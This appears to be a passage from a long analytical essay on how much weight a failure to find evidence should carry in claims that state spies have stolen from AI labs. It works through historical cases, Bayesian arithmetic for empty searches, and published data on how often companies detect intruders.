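### Five episodes

Sceptics can also point to the following past cases, in which officials or reporters lacked evidence and either took that as a bad sign or explained it away. Some went further than others.

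The plainest example is from 1942. On 14 February, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Lieutenant General John DeWitt, the army commander on the West Coast, recommended removing everyone of Japanese descent from the region. "The very fact that no sabotage has taken place to date," he wrote, was "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken." A week later, California Attorney General Earl Warren told a congressional committee that the lack of sabotage was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and that it convinced him "more than perhaps any other factor" that saboteurs were waiting for an agreed date.

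Both men had other arguments. The Western Defense Command's *Final Report, Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast, 1942*, which DeWitt issued to justify the removal, describes illicit radio signals, hundreds of nightly reports of signal lights, and submarine attacks on nearly every ship that left a West Coast port. It also emphasises that Japanese families lived near airfields and power lines. Warren, in his written statement, called Japanese community organisations "ideally adapted to carrying out a plan for mass sabotage". He was arguing from what people could do, and had no actual sabotage to cite. DeWitt went further and declared it impossible to tell loyal people from disloyal ones, so nobody could clear themselves.

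The government forced about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, into camps. In early 1944 Edward Ennis, head of the Justice Department's enemy alien unit, wrote to a colleague about the "numerous false statements" in DeWitt's report, including the claim of radio contact with submarines. Attorney General Francis Biddle (1944) told the interior secretary that the Federal Communications Commission had refuted parts of the report. *Memo regarding DeWitt's Final Report* (1944) urged the government to correct the public record, since lawyers were already citing the report in the Supreme Court case of Fred Korematsu, who had defied the removal order. The court ruled against him that December. In 1983 a federal commission found no documented act of sabotage or espionage by any Japanese American or resident Japanese alien on the West Coast.

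DeWitt and Warren claimed that the absence of sabotage confirmed a hidden enemy. They would have treated an act of sabotage as confirmation too, so no event in those ten weeks could have counted in the suspects' favour.

The second case is more hedged. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts known as Team B, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, write a rival assessment of Soviet aims, *Soviet Strategic Objectives*. One passage covers ways of finding submarines without listening for them, such as detecting their wakes. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on such research, but American intelligence had seen no working system. Team B found "the absence of a deployed system by this time" to be "difficult to understand" and wrote that the "implication could be that the Soviets have, in fact, deployed" some already.

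A more mundane explanation was that the research was hard and the Soviet Union was behind. A CIA study summarised in Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) found that the Soviet navy had nothing like the American network of underwater microphones, was weak at processing signals, and faced submarines much quieter than its own. Its best hope was to find an American submarine and follow it. Team B's inference was poor, though part of its guess was right. Soviet attack submarines did carry wake sensors, some of them probably at that time. But no public evidence shows that the Soviet Union could reliably find American missile submarines at sea, which was the danger that mattered.

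In the Iraqi case, analysts explained missing evidence as the result of concealment. An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 said that "we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts", and attributed this to "Baghdad's vigorous denial and deception efforts". Analysts had good reason to suspect concealment, because inspectors had uncovered a nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War that was far larger than Western agencies had thought, and Iraq had hidden its biological weapons work for years. But by 2002 most of the direct evidence was old. In 2005 a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that the analysts' working hypotheses had at some point become "more or less unrebuttable conclusions". Analysts had explained away or ignored contrary evidence. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical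 weapons stockpile in 1991.

Iraqi concealment was a sensible explanation for one missing piece of evidence, but analysts used it to explain every missing piece, which left them no way to find out that they were wrong. The Iraq case is the nearest parallel to the argument about AI companies, because China also has a proven record of hiding things.

Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, is often quoted alongside these cases, but his fits least well. In February 2005 he told the Senate Intelligence Committee, "I remain very concerned about what we are not seeing," meaning al-Qaeda members hiding in the United States. An internal FBI report that ABC News obtained a few weeks later said that the bureau had found no true sleeper agents there. A few real operatives had been discovered earlier, among them Ali al-Marri, whom al-Qaeda had sent to Illinois the day before the September 11 attacks.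 No large hidden network ever emerged, and the worst jihadist attacks of the next decade or so came from people outside any such network. But Mueller never said that silence proved there were hidden cells. He was expressing concern about what the FBI had missed, which was part of his job. Sceptics can fairly complain that he could have said the same thing in any year, whatever his agents had found.

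In the last case, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in October 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden chips "not much bigger than a grain of rice" on circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American server company. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The magazine relied on 17 sources, nearly all anonymous. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail, and Supermicro's shares fell by about 40% in a day. That December the company told its customers that an outside firm had tested a sample of its boards, old and new, and found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware".

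Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with a longer story and more than 50 sources. It now said that American spy chiefs had discovered the tampering years earlier and kept it largely secret while they studied it. That secrecy would explain why no outsider had seen a chip, but outsiders would also have seen none if the chips had never existed. Neither story produced a chip that independent experts could examine.

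The audit is weaker evidence than Supermicro made it sound. The company paid for it, and finding nothing in a sample does little to rule out an attack that might have affected only a few boards for chosen customers. Bloomberg also had a kind of evidence that DeWitt lacked, since some of its sources said they had seen or heard of actual tampering. Those sources may have been mistaken or described different things, but the reporters started from their testimony and then had to explain why the physical evidence was missing.

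### The reply

The obvious objection to this list is that sceptics chose it. These cases are well known because the feared thing didn't turn up, or not in the form people feared, just as Klaus Fuchs and Crypto AG are well known because it did. Iraq appears on both sides. Before 1991 the agencies saw and believed too little, and in 2002 they overcorrected, as an analyst who had learned only from the first mistake would have done.

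A claim can also be true even if it is hard to test. An outsider would find it nearly impossible to check whether somebody in Beijing read a stolen OpenAI document in 2024, but the claim could easily be right. Herley writes that untestable password advice may have value, and that the trouble is the lack of feedback on whether it works. A person who concludes that a theft didn't happen because nobody can test the claim is also making an error.

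The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) praises Team B for showing the CIA how easily analysts assume that an adversary thinks as they do, a mistake known as mirror-imaging. The lab official seems to have made that mistake about Chinese spies. So Team B's general warning can be useful even to people who think its reasoning about submarines was bad.

The believers' best reply is that planners don't need proof to take precautions. Sceptics should grant this for measures such as better logging or tighter access, which cost money and cause some inconvenience. The argument is much weaker for measures that burden people under suspicion. DeWitt also thought he was taking a precaution, and he left Japanese Americans no way to show that they had done nothing. Many researchers at American AI labs are Chinese nationals, and they are in the same position if a clean record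 can't count in their favour.

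## The case that silence counts in proportion to the search

Finding no breach should count as some evidence that none occurred, but how much depends on who looked and what they could have found. Investigators who spend three months in a company's logs have a fair chance of noticing many kinds of thief. A security official who only checks whether any Chinese model resembles his lab's work could notice only theft that shows up in such a model. On the third view of silence, which quantifies this difference, an empty search makes an intruder less probable whenever the search had some chance of finding one, though the drop may be tiny.

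The phrase "no evidence" can mean either that people searched and found nothing or that nobody searched. *Zvi’s Law of No Evidence*, a post on a discussion site about reasoning, uses the example of Bigfoot, the ape-like creature of North American legend. The lack of a sighting is evidence that Bigfoot doesn't exist if explorers looked for him, but not if nobody did.

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, opens with Earl Warren's 1942 remark that the lack of sabotage was ominous. Yudkowsky argued that if finding something would make a claim more probable, failing to find it must make the claim less probable, though it doesn't prove that the thing isn't there.

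### The arithmetic of an empty search

The basic result depends on p, the probability before the search that an intruder is present, and d, the probability that the search detects an intruder who is present. For now, we assume that the search never raises a false alarm. The values below are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

If 50 of 100 companies have an intruder, p is 0.5. A poor search with a d of 0.1 finds 5 intruders and misses 45. It also finds nothing at the 50 companies without an intruder, so it produces 95 clean reports. Of these, 45 are wrong, so the probability that a company with a clean report has an intruder is still about 0.47. A good search with a d of 0.8 finds 40 intruders and misses 10. It produces 60 clean reports, 10 of them wrong, so the probability falls to about 0.17.

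For any p and d, the chance that a company has an intruder whom the search misses is p(1 − d). The chance that it has no intruder is 1 − p, and then the search is bound to find nothing. Adding the two gives the total chance of silence, 1 − pd. The probability of an intruder after silence is the share of that total in which there is one:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, applied to silence. The result is lower than p unless d is zero or the person was already certain, in which case it equals p.

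If a search catches an intruder with probability d, it finds nothing with probability 1 − d when there is an intruder and with probability 1 when there isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 − d, and multiplying the earlier odds of an intrusion by it gives the new odds. For example, if the odds were even and the search catches 80% of intruders, finding nothing lowers the odds to one to five. A further search lowers the odds again only if it could catch intruders that the earlier one missed. Two firms that run the same scanning software will tend to miss the same intruders, so the second clean report adds little.

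### Searches that could and could not have found something

Logic textbooks have long listed "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, replied that such examples are weak but not faulty in form. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compared the ghost argument with "this drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". The drug argument is good if somebody ran proper trials. Its strength depends on how often the trials would catch a toxic drug, how often they would wrongly condemn a safe one, and how likely the drug was to be toxic before the trials. The ghost argument is weak because nobody has a test that would find a ghost, and ghosts were improbable to begin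 with.

Both sides of the argument about AI companies can fall into this pattern. The lab official inferred that nothing had been stolen because no look-alike model had appeared. Anyone who concludes that the labs must be penetrated because none has proved itself clean is making the ghost argument. The strength of either inference depends on what people would have seen if its conclusion were false.

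Hahn and colleagues also explain when a gap in a record is informative. If a railway timetable doesn't list Hatfield among a train's stops, a passenger can conclude that the train won't stop there, because timetables are meant to be complete. If a colleague hasn't said he will miss the staff picnic, we can conclude that he is coming if everyone has answered the invitation, but not if nobody has. An AI company's records vary in completeness. Its list of large transfers from the servers that hold model weights might be nearly as complete as a timetable, but the company has no record of what a researcher remembers after leaving.

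Hahn and colleagues gave 72 students arguments about a library catalogue, hospital notes, a timetable and newspaper reports of a secret treaty, and the students' ratings varied with the type of record. They were fairly willing to conclude that a library book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't say otherwise, rating that argument 6.2 out of 10 on average. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.6 and those from an unreliable one 3.2, and it made little difference whether the argument was positive or negative. These experiments show how people judge such arguments, but the case for judging them that way rests on the arithmetic.

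In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober worked through a case in which the chance of detection is very low. If two living species share an ancestor, and evolution moves in small steps, then intermediate forms must once have existed. If the species have separate origins, intermediates may or may not have existed. Finding a fossil of one therefore favours a shared ancestor, and failing to find one must favour separate origins, though usually only very slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that intermediates had a 50% chance of existing if the origins were separate, and that if they existed, there was a 1% chance of finding a fossil. A find is then twice as probable under shared ancestry as under separate origins. The probability of finding nothing is 99% under shared ancestry and 99.5% under separate origins, so finding nothing barely favours separate origins.

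Similarly, a theft is detected only if it leaves a trace and somebody finds that trace. If half of all thefts of some kind leave a trace in the logs, and investigators would find 60% of those traces, the probability of detection is 0.3. Linwei Ding's uploads left traces, but Google's first investigation missed most of them. Its clean verdict was therefore weak evidence that no theft had occurred, but a clean result from a full search of the same laptop's history would have been strong evidence.

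Sober also pointed out that people who fail to observe one thing have usually observed something else, and that they should describe everything they observed. "We found no intruder" and "we found no intruder, and three weeks of logs are missing" are different results, and the second may well be grounds for more suspicion. A month of silence from monitoring software that raises a false alarm most weeks may also be suspicious, because an intruder switching it off would explain the silence better than luck would. This is an exception to the rule that silence never makes an intruder more probable, and it arises because the software normally raises false alarms. But someone who notices this unusual silence has found a clue, which is very different from searching working logs and finding none.

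### A result cannot help the claim whichever way it comes out

Yudkowsky took the argument further in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, another post from 2007. Someone who is about to see the result of a search can work out in advance what they ought to believe after each possible result. If they average those future beliefs, weighting each by how likely the result is, they must get back to what they believe now. In symbols, with H for the claim and E for finding something:

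P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

By the law of iterated expectations, the probability of an intruder after a search must, on average, equal the probability before it. Suppose that probability starts at 0.5. A search that catches 80% of intruders has a 40% chance of finding one, which raises the probability to 1, and a 60% chance of finding nothing, which lowers it to about 0.17. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.5. A search that catches only 10% has a 5% chance of raising the probability to 1 and a 95% chance of lowering it to about 0.47. So a person who expects a search to find nothing because the search is poor is right to barely change their view when it finds nothing, but would be wrong to become more convinced that there is an intruder.

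Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. A bad life counted as proof of the accused woman's guilt, but so did a good one, because witches were said to try to look virtuous. Someone who attended a single trial would hear only one of these arguments and might find it reasonable. The flaw is apparent only when the two are compared, and Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.

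The rule also applies to milder arguments, such as Aschenbrenner's inference from Ding's theft to many undiscovered ones. That inference is fair, but if finding a thief at Google makes other thefts more probable, then a year in which Google looks equally hard and finds nobody must make them less probable. The effect may be very small, since Google missed Ding for so long, but it can't be zero.

### What is right about the suspicion of a skilled thief

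Someone worried about spies may object that this argument is too quick, because a search that finds nothing rules out unskilled intruders but leaves the professionals. The objection has some merit, which becomes clear once the calculation allows for more than one kind of intruder.

In another illustrative example, a company has no intruder with probability 0.50, a clumsy one with probability 0.30 and a skilled one with probability 0.20. The chance of an empty search is 1 with no intruder, 0.2 with a clumsy one and 0.9 with a skilled one. Multiplying each probability by the matching chance of an empty search gives 0.50, 0.06 and 0.18, which add up to 0.74. Dividing each product by 0.74 gives the probabilities after an empty search.

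Now suppose the company pays for a second, better search, which a skilled intruder escapes half the time and a clumsy one a tenth of the time. This search also finds nothing.

| Illustrative probability | Before | After an empty search | After a second, better search also finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intruder | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Clumsy intruder | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Skilled intruder | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
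| Some intruder, of either kind | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Skilled, if there is an intruder | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

After the first search, the probability of any intruder falls from 0.50 to 0.32, as the simple formula requires. But the probability of a skilled intruder rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.24, and the probability that an intruder is skilled, if there is one, nearly doubles, from 0.40 to 0.75.

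Much of the disagreement about silence comes from confusing these three quantities. Someone may correctly say that any intruder still hidden after a thorough search is probably very skilled, then conclude that the network probably contains a very skilled intruder, which is far from true in this example. The company can make the opposite mistake. It correctly says that an intruder is now less likely than before, and lets its customers conclude that a foreign intelligence service is less likely too. The first search gives no reassurance to customers who worry only about skilled intruders.

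The probability of a skilled intruder rose from 0.20 to 0.24 because the first search was poor at catching skilled intruders and there was a substantial chance of a clumsy one for it to rule out. Finding nothing raises the probability of any possibility under which that result was more likely than it was overall. Here, a skilled intruder would escape the search 90% of the time, while the overall chance of finding nothing was 74%. The second search was better at catching skilled intruders, so finding nothing lowered the probability of one to 0.15. The first search would also have lowered it, to about 0.18, if there had been no chance of a clumsy intruder and the starting probabilities had been 0.80 for no intruder and 0.20 for a skilled one.

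Yudkowsky's rule also applies to this rise. If an empty search raises the probability of a skilled intruder to 0.24, finding an intruder has to lower it, here to about 0.08, because whoever the search finds is almost certainly clumsy. This example assumes at most one intruder per company. If break-ins tend to come in groups, finding a clumsy thief could instead raise the chance of a skilled one. Some of Yudkowsky's readers defended Warren with a similar argument, that a lack of petty sabotage might point to an organised network waiting to act. The lack of sabotage could in principle make an organised network more probable, but it would still make a network of any kind less probable.

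"Skilled" also doesn't mean the same as "working for a state". If China doesn't bother to use its best methods against weak defences, as Buchanan's work suggests, then much of the probability of Chinese theft belongs in the clumsy row, and a decent search that finds nothing should reduce that probability a lot.

### Adding stealth after every failure

Someone sure that a company has an intruder can respond to an empty search by deciding that the intruder is stealthier than they thought. In the formula, this means lowering d after seeing the result. If they lower it to zero, the probability after silence is the same as it was before the search.

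Stealth can at most stop the silence from counting against the claim. If there is no intruder, the search is certain to find nothing, so even a stealthy intruder can't make that result more likely. A perfectly stealthy intruder makes it equally likely, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1, and the search then neither supports the claim nor counts against it. Any confidence the person has must come from other evidence, such as the weak defences or the insiders who told the Harris brothers about thefts.

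Changing d after a search finds nothing is still cheating, and over several searches the effect is large. Suppose a person starts with a probability of 0.5 that there is an intruder, and says that each search has an even chance of catching one who is present. After five independent searches that find nothing, their probability should fall to about 0.03. If they instead decide after each search that this intruder would have escaped anyway, it stays at 0.5.

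A person can fairly suspect an unusually stealthy intruder if they allow for one before the search begins. Suppose they assign a probability of 0.25 to an intruder no search could find, 0.25 to one that each search has an even chance of catching, and 0.5 to no intruder. After the same five empty searches, the total probability of an intruder is about 0.34, nearly all of it on the undetectable one. Further empty searches will never bring the total below a third. Someone who began with 0.8 on an undetectable intruder and 0.2 on none would stay at 0.8 however many searches found nothing. Their arithmetic would be correct, but since no search could change their estimate, any argument would have to be about why they began at 0.8.

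### Hypotheses about people who hide

Philosophers have argued over a similar problem in the study of conspiracy theories. Brian Keeley's *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999) uses the term neutrally, for any explanation of an event in which a small group acting in secret plays an important part. The Watergate scandal counts, and state espionage would too.

Keeley thought it unfair to condemn conspiracy theories merely because nobody can refute them. Neutrinos are hard to detect because they pass through almost everything, but a president covering up a burglary is actively trying to avoid detection. Keeley argued that investigators who insisted on refutable claims would have dropped Watergate, and later the Iran-Contra affair, too early, because Richard Nixon and Oliver North were obstructing the inquiries. If powerful people really are hiding evidence, one should expect evidence to be missing,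 and saying so isn't just an excuse to save the theory.

He thought the fault lay in the growing distrust that some theories need to survive. His example is a theory about the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which held that agents of the federal firearms bureau knew of the plot, failed to stop it and covered up their blunder. When the FBI investigated and reported no such thing, believers had to count it as part of the cover-up, along with any reporters who must have come across the truth. Each failure to find evidence adds more people to the supposed secret. Eventually the believer has to distrust so many institutions that little is left to base any belief on.

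A claim of undetected theft from an AI company can do fairly well on this test. If a Chinese intelligence service copied files and nobody noticed, only the service has a secret to keep, and the auditors who found nothing honestly missed it. The claim that insiders know of regular thefts does less well, because people at the company also have to keep quiet, and perhaps their lawyers, their investors and the government too. It runs into the kind of problem Keeley describes if its defenders have to add the auditors, the FBI and the rival labs to the cover-up as each reports finding nothing.

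Keeley went too far when he wrote that, against opponents who hide, a lack of evidence "can and ought to be construed as supporting" the theory. Giulia Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, found this hard to make sense of, since evidence that seems to count against a conspiracy can at most be neutral. The arithmetic supports her on whether there is any intruder at all. Keeley's claim can hold only for a narrower hypothesis, such as the one about a skilled intruder after a poor search, and only within the limits already described.

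Napolitano herself criticises a way of believing in conspiracies. She calls a belief in a conspiracy self-insulated if the believer uses the conspiracy itself to dismiss any contrary evidence that might turn up in normal circumstances, and she argues that this is never rational. Evidence can leave a rational person's confidence unchanged only if the person is already certain, which nobody should be about a secret plot, or if the evidence is equally likely whether or not the plot exists. A claim that no possible evidence could affect would have to be so vague that it fitted everything. "The attacks of 11 September were part of a conspiracy by people who are hiding the truth" fits any discovery because it predicts nothing in particular, whereas "Officials demolished the towers with explosives" predicts explosive residue, which investigators can look for.

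"The labs are penetrated" is closer to the vague kind of claim. A more specific claim, invented here for illustration, is that an intruder copied one lab's best model over its network in March 2025. That would have sent several terabytes out of the building, so complete traffic records for the month that showed no such transfer would be strong evidence against the claim. A believer could reply that the thief must have carried the model out on a hard drive. That is possible, but it is a new claim that needs its own evidence.

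Napolitano also distinguishes good and bad reasons for distrusting a source. Her example is Anna, who believes that drug companies are hiding a link between vaccines and autism. Anna could reasonably ignore doctors and journalists if she had independent grounds to distrust them, but if she starts to distrust them only because they contradict her, she is protecting her belief. Similarly, someone who discounts Google's internal investigations because Google closed the Ding case too early has a good independent reason, while someone who trusted an auditor until the auditor found nothing has no such reason for doubt.

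On Napolitano's account, two people can make the same claim while only one of them holds it in a self-insulated way. Marc Andreessen's posts of March 2024 don't show whether he holds his claim that way. To find out, we would have to see how he responds to a good search that finds nothing.

### Disputed numbers and thieves who adapt

The formula determines how much an empty search should change a person's estimate, but not what that estimate should be beforehand. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a believer starts at 0.95 and a doubter at 0.05. After an empty search that catches 80% of intruders, the believer is at about 0.79 and the doubter at about 0.01. Both have reasoned correctly, and they still disagree. A single search would need to catch about 95% of such intruders to bring the believer below even odds. Someone who starts at "almost certainly" for sound reasons can therefore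 reasonably remain a believer after a good deal of silence.

The detection probability, d, is just as open to dispute. Critics of conspiracy theories often say that a real plot of a given age would have come to light by now, which implies that d is high. Keeley thought that bureaucracies leak too much to keep an explosive secret for long. Kurtis Hagen, an independent scholar, examined four sources that people cite for this view, including Keeley's article and an especially detailed one by David Grimes, and found their arguments unconvincing. Known plots and thefts are a poor guide to d because they include only the ones that came out.

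Silence is still evidence when d is unknown. Someone who thinks d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8 can use the average, 0.45, for a single search. If they began with a 0.5 probability that a breach had occurred, finding nothing should lower it to about 0.35. It should stay at 0.5 only if they are sure the search could not have detected a breach.

Thieves also respond to searches. If a company announces that it now checks for large uploads, a thief can send the data out in small pieces, and a d measured last year will be too high for this year. Napolitano accepts that conspirators may change their behaviour once they hear what investigators expect. But she argues that if they could spoil *every* prediction, the right response would be to suspend judgement, and believing in the plot would still be unjustified. She adds that they can't change what they have already done. A thief who learns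 of a new search can be more careful next time and may be able to delete some old logs, but may be unable to reach copies on backup systems, at a cloud provider or with a former accomplice. A new search of old records can therefore have a better chance of finding a past theft than the company's monitoring had when the theft happened.

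## How likely is a company to notice a state intruder?

How much a clean search should count depends on how likely it was to find an intruder. People who believe that China copies everything from the American labs have to assume that the labs would almost never notice, while people who are reassured when no breach is found have to assume that the labs usually would. Neither group can cite a measurement from an AI company. The closest figures cover other industries and come mostly from firms that companies hire after a break-in.

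### What dwell times leave out

Dwell time, an often-quoted measure, is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the break-ins investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days.

Mandiant also recorded that victims noticed the intrusion first in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%. Announcing an intrusion suits a gang that wants a ransom but not a spy service. Excluding those cases, victims noticed first about 60% of the time. The remaining cases still include both spies and criminals, and criminals have less reason to stay hidden for months.

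None of these figures is a detection probability, because they all leave out the intrusions that nobody found. Suppose spies break into 100 companies and only 40 ever discover the intrusion, half of them within 122 days. The published median would be 122 days. It would be the same if 90 companies had discovered the intrusion, half of them within 122 days.

Median dwell time can even rise because defenders have improved. If investigators get a better tool and use it to find ten spies who have been hiding for three years, the victims are safer but the median goes up. Mandiant attributes the 2025 increase mainly to long-running espionage and to North Koreans working in companies' IT jobs. The increase could mean that there were more of these intruders or that investigators got better at finding them.

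The figures are also biased in the other direction. A company that catches an intruder within an hour may never call Mandiant, so they leave out some of the quickest detections.

Half of the spies in Mandiant's espionage cases stayed hidden for more than 122 days, and spies who were never discovered are not counted in those cases. If Mandiant's cases are otherwise typical, the chance of noticing a spy within four months is therefore at most about one half. A lab that has seen nothing suspicious for four months has learned little about whether a spy got in during that time.

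### Thirteen months inside American companies

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a spying campaign in which the intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Google suspects they are linked to China. The victims included American law firms, software providers and technology companies. The intruders installed BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that let them return whenever they liked, on network equipment and other systems that can't run the usual monitoring software and that security teams often forget they have.

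Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. If such a company discovered a BRICKSTORM intrusion of average length, it would have lost the first 303 days of records, more than three quarters of the total. Yoder and colleagues often couldn't establish how the intruders had got in. In several cases the intruders had already removed the backdoor and investigators found it only in old backups, so a search of the live machines alone would have missed it. At one victim, the intruders installed a new copy after the investigation had started, so even a correct finding that the systems were clean could have been out of date within days.

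Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026* that network devices have little storage, so investigators may find few traces to confirm an intrusion. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, also reports that technology companies accounted for 17% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, more than any other type of victim.

The 393-day average may well have been too low, because it covers only the intrusions that investigators had found by September 2025. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reported that Google expected companies to keep finding traces for at least two more years. Some of those later finds will have much longer dwell times.

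The BRICKSTORM intrusions complicate both sides of the argument about AI companies. Investigators found these capable, probably Chinese spies, so the chance of detecting such intruders isn't zero. But in early 2025, many technology companies with the spies already in their networks could truthfully have said they knew of no breach.

### A customer notices first

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people who used Microsoft's cloud service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official American inquiry, linked the hackers to the Chinese government. They used a stolen signing key, a secret code, to forge the digital passes that Microsoft's servers accept as proof that a user has logged in. Their victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China.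 They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to monitor a log of who had opened which items in its mailboxes. On 15 June they saw something odd in the mail system, and the next day the rule produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

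The log was available only to customers who paid for a premium licence, so an equally alert team on a cheaper plan couldn't have written the rule. A victim's chance of detecting the same hackers therefore depended partly on its licence. Lawmakers criticised Microsoft for charging extra, and in July 2023 it agreed to offer the better logging free, according to CIO Dive.

Microsoft identified the other 21 organisations after the State Department's call. Microsoft shut the hackers out before the end of June, so nobody can tell whether some of those organisations would have noticed eventually. The hackers may also have started earlier than the published date of 15 May, because Microsoft worked from logs that normally go back only 30 days.

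The theft of the key is even more relevant to AI companies than the theft of the emails. The key was tiny and very valuable, and Microsoft has no record of anyone taking it. Its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, but nine months later the company still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft learned that the hackers had it only because they used it against customers who were watching for intrusions. A lab's customers would be much less help in detecting a theft of its weights, since their own logs wouldn't show someone copying them.

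### A search that found nobody

In July 2025, CISA (the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency) and the Coast Guard published the results of a very different search. An unnamed operator of critical infrastructure had invited them to check whether anyone had broken in. Their analysts searched its computers, network and industrial control systems for traces of specific hacking techniques, and found no sign of an intruder.

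They also explained that they couldn't properly hunt for intruders who log in with real passwords and use software already on the machines, as sophisticated hackers often do. The operator's workstations didn't send their event logs to its central system, and the logs didn't record the full commands that people had run. The central records lacked detail and didn't go back far enough for a thorough review of past activity. The analysts also had no baseline of normal activity for comparison.

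This gap in the logs was serious because the same analysts found administrator passwords stored in plain text and shared across many workstations. With the operator's permission, they used one of these passwords to log in to a workstation and then move to another. An intruder could have done the same, and the logs that might have shown it were missing.

The clean result was therefore fairly strong evidence against some kinds of intruder but weak evidence against others. Suppose the search would have caught 70% of intruders who brought their own malicious software but only 10% of those who used stolen passwords. By the rule in the previous section, finding nothing multiplies the odds of the first kind of intruder, compared with no intruder at all, by 0.3, and the odds of the second kind by 0.9. The operator would then have much less reason to worry about malicious software, but nearly as much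 as before to worry about stolen passwords.

CISA's list of gaps lets readers judge the result in this way, which they could not do from a bare announcement that outside experts had found no breach.

### Three ways to measure detection

The most direct way for a company to measure its chance of detecting an intruder is to hire a red team, a group of hackers who attack the company with its permission, and count how often the security staff notice. Mandiant advises companies to time how long their staff take to detect and respond to such tests. RAND (2024) recommended that AI companies facing state hackers try to steal their own model weights, both by hand and with automated tools.

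Suppose the staff don't know about the tests and notice 3 out of 12. The best estimate of the detection probability is 25%, but with so few tests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%. The estimate also applies only to intruders who resemble the testers. A top intelligence service may have better tools, which would make its intruders harder to notice. But a spy who stays for a year gives the staff more chances to notice than a tester who leaves after two weeks.

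A company can also plant decoys, such as a file with a tempting name that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. If someone opens it, the company has strong evidence of an intruder or a nosy employee. A year in which nobody opens it is harder to interpret, since a thief who knows exactly what to look for may ignore it. The company can estimate how often intruders ignore decoys by leaving some for its red team without telling them. A quiet year is fairly reassuring if 8 out of 10 testers open a decoy, but not if only one does.

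A third method compares the real intrusions that two teams find to estimate how many remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

Suppose that two teams separately search the same 200 companies. The first team finds 10 intrusions and the second finds 8, and 4 of these are on both lists. The first team found 4 of the second team's 8, so it seems to catch about half of all intrusions. If its own 10 finds are half of the total, there are about 20:

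total ≈ (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common = (10 × 8) / 4 = 20

Between them the teams found 14 different intrusions, which leaves about 6 that both missed.

This calculation assumes that the teams' finds are independent, meaning that the second team is as likely to find an intrusion the first team missed as one it found. In practice, both teams will probably find the careless intruders and miss the careful ones. If there were another 30 intrusions that neither team had the tools to detect, the teams' lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 20 when the true number was 50. It is therefore safer to treat the result as a minimum. However, the estimate can also be too high if the first search scares off some intruders, because the second team will then find fewer of the intrusions that the first team found.

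The method doesn't work if the teams find nothing, because the formula then becomes zero divided by zero. This makes it more useful for a survey of many companies than for a search of one AI lab.

### Weights and one-sentence secrets

RAND's 2024 report, which set out the five security levels, is about keeping thieves out and gives no detection probabilities. RAND interviewed about thirty experts, including security staff from leading AI companies. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about what would stop a state. Some thought level 3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top intelligence service. RAND concluded that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

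RAND's one claim about detection is that most advanced intruders "persist for years before discovery". But the 2017 study it cites measures how long software flaws stay unknown, which can be years even if no intruder goes undetected that long. Mandiant's median of four months and the BRICKSTORM average of thirteen months are more direct evidence of how long intruders go unnoticed, though they exclude those who are still hidden.

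More recent estimates still put the labs below the level needed to resist states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the labs' unreleased models, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights, thought most were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4, but pointed out that no lab publishes this information. If these estimates are right, a capable state could probably get into most labs, though the estimates don't show whether the lab would notice.

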